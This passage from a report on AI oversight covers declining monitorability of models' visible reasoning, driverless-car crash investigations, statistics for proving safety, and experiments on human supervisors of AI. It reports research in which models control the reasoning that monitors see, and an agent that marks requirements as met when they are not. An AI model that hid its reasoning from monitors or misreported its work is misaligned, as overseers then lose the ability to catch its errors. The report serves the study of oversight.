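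The November results are more worrying than earlier ones. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their visible reasoning, and that this control weakened with more training after the base stage. The November study found that such training can strengthen it. Both findings could be true, since the effect may depend on the kind of training, but the March result is no longer very reassuring. The trend also appears outside OpenAI. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

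Developers may be able to restore some of what a model's reasoning reveals about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model isn't learning to pass a monitor's checks. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing after earlier training. However, text can predict an answer well without having produced it, so a model that scores well on this reward could still fail a planted-hint test.

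## What field records and trials of deployed systems show

When a deployed system hurts someone, investigators can use recorded evidence instead of relying on explanations the model generates. Driverless cars, for example, log what their sensors detected, how the software labeled it and what commands went to the brakes and steering. Investigators can compare these logs with video and usually establish what the system did, often to a fraction of a second, but it is much harder to establish why the learned part of the system did it.

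A driverless car combines learned models, which recognize objects and predict their movements, with code that engineers wrote. People also decide where the car may drive and who supervises it. A crash can result from any of these, but only the learned models are opaque to their developers.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if necessary. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame.

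A self-driving Uber SUV detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. At 45 miles per hour, the car was about 370 feet away from her. A car braking hard from that speed needs roughly 100 feet to stop. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

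By then the car could not have stopped in time. Full braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 20 miles per hour, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber relied on the operator to act in those cases. The operator was looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

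Only the changing labels point to a learned model, and ordinary software made them far more dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it was going, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers made both choices, and anyone reading the code or the specification could have found them.

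The remaining failures were Uber's as an organization. It had turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had gone from two operators in each car to one. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. (Experiments on supervision help explain why an operator's attention drifts.)

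IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode over 18 months. Most were minor, but one car hit a post in a bicycle lane, and another time the safety driver had to take over to avoid a head-on collision.

The NTSB treated the system's failure to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle as a foreseeable limit of a system still in development, and faulted Uber for not planning around it. Its findings don't explain why the system failed to recognize her. Focusing on the planning seems right, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down. Neither the operator nor an emergency brake would have needed to know what went wrong inside the classifier.

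### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too. It then drove about 20 feet to pull over at the curb, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes the results. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the curb. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

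Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor bump. In this case the software carried it out on the basis of false information about the collision and about the car's own position. Someone could have fixed the result without improving the camera model at all, for example by having the car stay put after any impact with a person. (What a machine should do when it has to stop is an engineering subject of its own.)

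Exponent could therefore tie the perception failure to one camera and a few seconds. It is less clear why the software lost track of the legs after detecting them. Cruise paid for Exponent's report while under investigation and released it with redactions, so outsiders cannot fully check the analysis. But the report was not especially favorable to Cruise. Fox Business notes the report's finding that a human driver would have done better.

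A log also helps only the people who get to see it. Anyone with the recordings of the Cruise crash could tell that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired wrote a separate report on who had told regulators what, and a judge handling the case at the state's utilities commission ordered Cruise to submit it.

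### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Alphabet, began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction. This put passengers and road workers at risk.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, contains Waymo's own chronology of the events that led to a recall. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways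 without a driver. Because Waymo owns the cars, it carries out the recall by updating their software.

The filing attributes the problem to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. Better perception is needed if the car doesn't recognize a closure, but a car that recognizes it and enters anyway, perhaps to keep away from something in the next lane, needs software that ranks dangers differently.

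Waymo may have written "and/or" because some cars made one mistake and some the other, or because companies tend to word legal filings broadly. But the form has a separate space for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank in both the June version, filed before the fix was ready, and the July version. Waymo may have known the cause, but its filings give the public only a description of the behavior.

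The fix covered both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closure. The company began installing the update on June 16 and finished by June 29.

Even after the fix, Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that an officer had to swerve in front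 of the car to slow it down.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also considered that the corrective measures taken after the May incidents had failed. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets and filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways, although it was still testing them there with trained specialists on board.

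Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Eleven incidents in 40 days, after a fix for the same problem, are hard to call isolated. But nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must show its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to the freeways. A complete explanation of the earlier failures would probably help Waymo meet this requirement, but would not be enough, because Waymo has to provide evidence of how its cars behave.

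### Other fixes and other failures

Like the freeway fix, Waymo's fix for school buses is in doubt. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

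Sometimes the recorded behavior helps narrow down the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars, on faster roads, could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, slow down, and then fail to stop. In those cases the car had detected the water, so the fault lay in its response. The second of the November recalls came after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on November 6.

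In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports that both NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations. This may be the most serious open case and the one with the least public explanation so far.

Much less has been recorded about robots outside the car industry. In June 2026, the Slovak business daily Hospodárske noviny reported that a robot had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, links the incident to the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and presents the question of blame as unresolved.

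An operator with a remote control might have triggered a kick like this, a preset routine might have run while the child stood too close, or a learned controller might have thrown out a leg to keep the robot's balance. Only the last would be a failure of a learned model. All three might look the same on a bystander's video, so telling them apart would take the robot's own record of its commands and movements.

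Police in Germany confiscated a robot in October after it groped a 16-year-old girl, and began investigating whether young men had been controlling it, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). If they were, this is a case of human misconduct, unrelated to the opacity of neural networks.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Finding out whether a system is more or less dangerous than the people it replaces requires counting all the outcomes, including the uneventful ones. Individual incidents, however well documented, cannot show this.

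Waymo has published the largest such count for driverless cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers. Potter adds that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

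Waymo ran this study itself, comparing its cars' crashes with an estimate of how often people crash in similar driving. It did not randomly assign trips to Waymos and human drivers, and the estimate requires assumptions, for instance about how many minor crashes people never report.

Still, the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers would have to be more than five times the true rate for Waymo's cars to be no safer than people. An 82% reduction means the cars have 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have an estimated 100.

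This record is consistent with California's ban, because a system can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a specific fault that endangers road workers. The analysis counts crashes, so a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds crash-free miles to the total. The data also end in June, before the incidents of October and November.

### The Swedish mammography trial

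A randomized trial avoids the need to estimate what would have happened without the AI. Researchers led from Lund University in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast cancer screening to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

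Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* covers both cancers found at screening and *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
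|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the screening met that standard. It is also unclear how much women gain from the extra detections. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have caused no trouble for years, or ever.

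Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the screening method, apart from chance differences. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of the AI without knowing how it worked. What they measured was a combination of one AI system with Swedish radiologists who made the final decisions, and it might not perform the same way in a country with fewer specialists. The trial also can't tell any of the 82 women with interval cancers whether the AI missed something on her mammogram, or why. (Whether a good record can stand in for such an explanation is partly an ethical and legal question.)

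### How much a clean record proves

Neither study helps much with events so rare that they may not have happened yet. If a system has completed n trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero or just too low to have produced a failure so far. The *rule of three* in statistics says that, with 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

The derivation takes a few lines. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

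- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If a delivery robot passes 300 pedestrians without hitting one, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of pedestrians it might hit. If it passes 30,000 without hitting one, the bound falls to 0.01%.

Kalra and Paddock, two RAND Corporation researchers, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover this distance.

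The test is harsher than it looks. Over 275 million miles, a system exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to have three deaths, and it would have only a 5% chance of getting through with none. A system ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. Each death also increases the distance needed to show that the system is no worse than people:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity |
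|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 270 million miles come very close to the first figure, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. Counting this death raises the requirement to at least 435 million miles. Waymo was plainly not at fault, but it would be unfair to exclude the death, because the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths of drivers hit while waiting at a light. Injury crashes are far more common, so for now we can learn more from comparing them than from comparing deaths.

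### When the miles do not add up

The rule of three applies only when every trial is a fair sample of the same system doing the same job. Driverless cars don't meet this condition in several ways.

Waymo has updated its software repeatedly, so its 270 million miles combine the records of many versions. A strict analysis would restart the count with each version, but then no company could ever finish. Pooling the miles would be harmless if updates only made the cars safer, and would even understate the safety of the latest version. But an update can introduce new faults, as in the toy braking network, where the step that corrected one answer changed parameters that the other answers depend on. An update may also fail to remove the old fault, as with the closed lanes and the school buses.

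The places where the cars drive change too. Miles on city streets in Phoenix provide little evidence about driving on freeways, and Waymo did not offer passengers freeway rides until November 2025. The human benchmark also covers different conditions. The national rate of 1.09 includes country roads, icy roads and drunk drivers, so a taxi service in warm cities should beat it even if its cars drive no better than a careful person.

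Failures also come in clusters. Seven Waymos entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on the same day, and five did so in Phoenix a month earlier. Human drivers' mistakes vary from person to person, but cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. Their trips are therefore not independent trials, and a thousand uneventful trips past one well-marked closure provide much less evidence of safety than a thousand past different closures.

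Rare conditions are the hardest to cover, because even a huge number of miles can include very few of them. If a particular hazard comes up once in a million miles, a car will encounter it about 270 times in 270 million miles. Even if the car handles every encounter correctly, its failure rate for that hazard could still be as high as about 1.1%. A hazard that comes up once in 54 million miles would occur about five times, and after five successes the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. A pedestrian thrown under the car by another driver, as in San Francisco in 2023, may well be that rare.

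## Experiments with people who supervise AI

Companies often deal with rare, unexplained failures by having a person supervise the system, such as a safety driver, a doctor who confirms a diagnosis, or a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code. This protects people only if the supervisor notices when the system is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people AI advice that contains known errors and counting how many they catch. Many of these experiments also test whether explanations help.

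### One bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a model simple enough to show in full. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price.

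One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula overpriced it. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. (By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Seeing a simple formula helped people predict the model's prices, but it did not help them recognize when those prices were wrong.

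Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. Their later experiments support this. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, a message told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

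### More agreement, fewer errors caught

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in nearly all of these studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore raise their accuracy, even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

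Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for two kinds of task: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People and the AI were about equally good at these tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence beat both, with 89%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made no real difference, at 88%.

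Overall, the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. With book reviews, however, highlighting the AI's reasons when it was wrong raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people found those particular reviews easy, so they may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Average accuracy can rise even as a supervisor catches fewer of an AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 84 right, and a supervisor accepts 80% of its answers, whether right or wrong. On average, the supervisor accepts 67.2 of the right answers and corrects 3.2 of the 16 wrong ones, so 70.4 final answers are right. Now suppose an explanation raises acceptance to 90% for right and wrong answers alike. The total rises to 77.2, but the supervisor catches only 1.6 errors, half as many as before.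 If each uncaught error could injure someone, the explanation has made the supervisor less useful.

### Doctors who accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The review's clearest evidence comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

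| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect against this. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked about three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from deliberately biased ones. Half also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

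| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point drop to a 7.2-point gain, and even the largest gain would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

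The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations showed the models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy still did not recover, so an explanation can correctly show a model's fault but fail to help because its reader does not act on it.

General training about AI does not prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.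 Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others, after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

### When a person adds something

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

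The most important factor was whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from another team's study. On photographs of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

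This is bad news for supervision because AI keeps getting better at the tasks that people supervise. But the averages weight every error equally, so a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would kill someone.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pooled results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session and were never told whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback (g = 0.30) and with worse results when they did not (g = −0.31).

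The difference is large, but it comes from comparing separate studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. The positive figure could also be due to chance. It still makes sense that feedback would matter, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which answers were wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

The experiments from 2026 mostly confirm the older finding. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people rely on the AI more, mainly when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI's advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the result does not show that explanations helped people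 tell the two apart.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging AI support by how well people decide and recover from errors, not only by their confidence and trust. It also concludes that different kinds of decisions may need different kinds of support. One possible reason is that a reader can check a written argument about a logic puzzle line by line, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray contains no argument to check.

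*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes another experiment that fits this reading. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources and inconsistencies both give the reader something to check, although a fluent model may produce few visible inconsistencies.

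### Checking work that an agent has finished

An AI agent carries out many steps before a person sees the result, so its supervisor has more to check than a single answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had an error that an automatic test caught, and in the rest it had an error that the test missed. The instructions said that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

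Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the test missed. When they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a display to help people check the work of an agent that looks up information on the web. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using both this display and an ordinary record of the agent's steps.

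People who correctly identified an error did so faster with the new display (g = −0.65). Participants' overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the agent sometimes marked a requirement as met when it wasn't.

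### Long watches and late takeovers

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. It tends to decline during long, uneventful watches, and a reliable system makes this worse because the supervisor has little to correct. Suppose a system makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions and a supervisor reviews 200 decisions a day. The supervisor will encounter a serious error once every 50 working days on average, and will have to notice it after weeks of approving correct decisions.

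In the study of coding agents, participants' attention may have faded quickly. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These 11 cases come from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The sessions were also short and busy, and experiments like this can't show how someone performs in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

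A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to regain control, and the machine keeps moving in the meantime. This *takeover time* includes looking up, understanding the situation, deciding what to do and starting to do it.

A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly another 210 feet. The delays in the table are assumptions, because real delays depend on the person, the warning and what the person was doing.

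| Assumed delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95 feet | 305 feet |
| 5 seconds | 480 feet | 690 feet |
| 10 seconds | 950 feet | 1,160 feet |

If a stopped truck is 400 feet ahead, a supervisor who brakes after one second stops with 95 feet to spare. One who needs five seconds to react hits the truck at full speed before braking. If the car in the Tempe crash had alerted its operator when it first detected the woman, the operator would have had about four seconds to start braking.

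A person supervising a robot may have no time to intervene. An arm moving at 3 feet per second reaches someone 18 inches away in half a second. The supervisor can decide when such a robot may run, but can't react to each movement.

### Approving one action after another

Many AI agents ask a person's permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement wears down the abilities people need to oversee the agents. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

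The argument begins with *approval fatigue*, in which people who must approve a long series of requests stop paying close attention to them. They also lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the system is doing and why it matters, because they no longer do the work themselves. Over months, they get worse at that work too. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation": the more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

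Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to systems that learn from human feedback. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, a tired supervisor's quick approvals reward the agent for plans that are easy to skim. Further training could then unintentionally make the agent's errors harder to notice.

One objection they discuss is that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of their evidence for mental decline is also preliminary, such as self-reports by programmers and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The evidence that people often approve actions without checking them properly is better, and it includes the experiments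 with coding and web agents.

The amount of material to review is a problem in itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day, the difference is 96 reviews a day.

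*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky an action is and whether anyone can reverse it.

### Conditions under which supervision worked

Some supervisors did catch errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who worked with a language model noticed most of its *hallucinations*, or made-up statements, and made fewer errors overall than they did without it. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, though this figure excludes any they missed. The cardiologists were experts in the work they were checking, which fits the pooled finding that people add most when they are good at the task.

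Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer also seems to help. In the apartment experiments, the formula no longer did harm when people had written down their own prices first. That comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized test. Forming an opinion first also takes time, and a doctor who makes a full diagnosis before looking at the AI's saves none by using the AI.

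An easier approach is to tell supervisors which cases need their attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, but the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial doesn't show how much each part of the warning helped, and the traffic light would be little help with errors that all the models share.

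Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to check whether supervisors catch them. This makes errors less rare and measures the supervisor's catch rate, which an employer otherwise has to guess. If an employer plants one error a day among the 200 decisions in the earlier example, the supervisor sees 50 planted errors for every real one. A supervisor who catches 30 of the 50 has a true catch rate of roughly 46% to 72%, if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The employer can respond to poor results by giving the supervisor a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

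Supervisors also need a manageable workload. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewing related actions together. Participants in the coding study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the error, but a quota of ten reviews an hour would have left an average of only six minutes for each task.

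Finally, a supervisor needs the authority to stop the system and no reason to avoid using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody approve an action they benefit from, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The experiments provide little evidence about this condition because their participants could overrule the AI without consequences, while a worker who halts a production line over a false alarm may be held responsible.

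### How far the laboratory resembles the job

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and describes research as disconnected from practice. The experiments differ from real supervision jobs in ways that could make supervisors look worse or better at supervising than they are.

Many participants were online workers who had never seen the system and had little at stake. Professionals who use a tool for years may learn where it fails, provided they find out about its errors. On the other hand, errors are far more common in experiments than they should be in a deployed system. The AI was wrong in 30% of the mammogram cases after the trust-building phase, and in half of the cases in the study that gave doctors flawed advice from ChatGPT. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them. In the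 web agent study, many repeated the agent's task themselves to check it, and several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists doing their real jobs found more cancers with AI than without it. This is compatible with the sharp drop in the mammogram experiment, which occurred only when the AI's suggestion was wrong, because a good system is rarely wrong. But the trial measured how many cancers the radiologists and the AI found together, and that number would have been high even if the radiologists had caught few of the AI's mistakes.

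## Limits on action that do not depend on understanding the model

A human supervisor will miss some errors and react too late to others, so engineers can also restrict what a machine is able to do, so that a bad output does little harm even if nobody notices it. These restrictions make up a *safety envelope*, a set of limits on action that a separate mechanism enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, a speed limiter on a truck works however the driver behaves, and the mechanic who fits it doesn't need to predict what the driver will do.

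### Where a system may act and what it may do

The broadest limit is the *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which a system may act. ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robots, covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and where the people near the robots are working adults (ISO, 2025). Meeting this standard would not make a robot fit for a public show like the one where a robot reportedly kicked a child. In *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, Singh (2026) holds the operator responsible if a robot causes harm in a setting it was not designed for.

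Keeping a self-driving car off freeways is much easier than keeping it out of construction zones, because a map shows where the freeways are, while the car has to recognize a construction zone from cones and signs. When Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether, it replaced a boundary that depends on perception with one that needs only a map.

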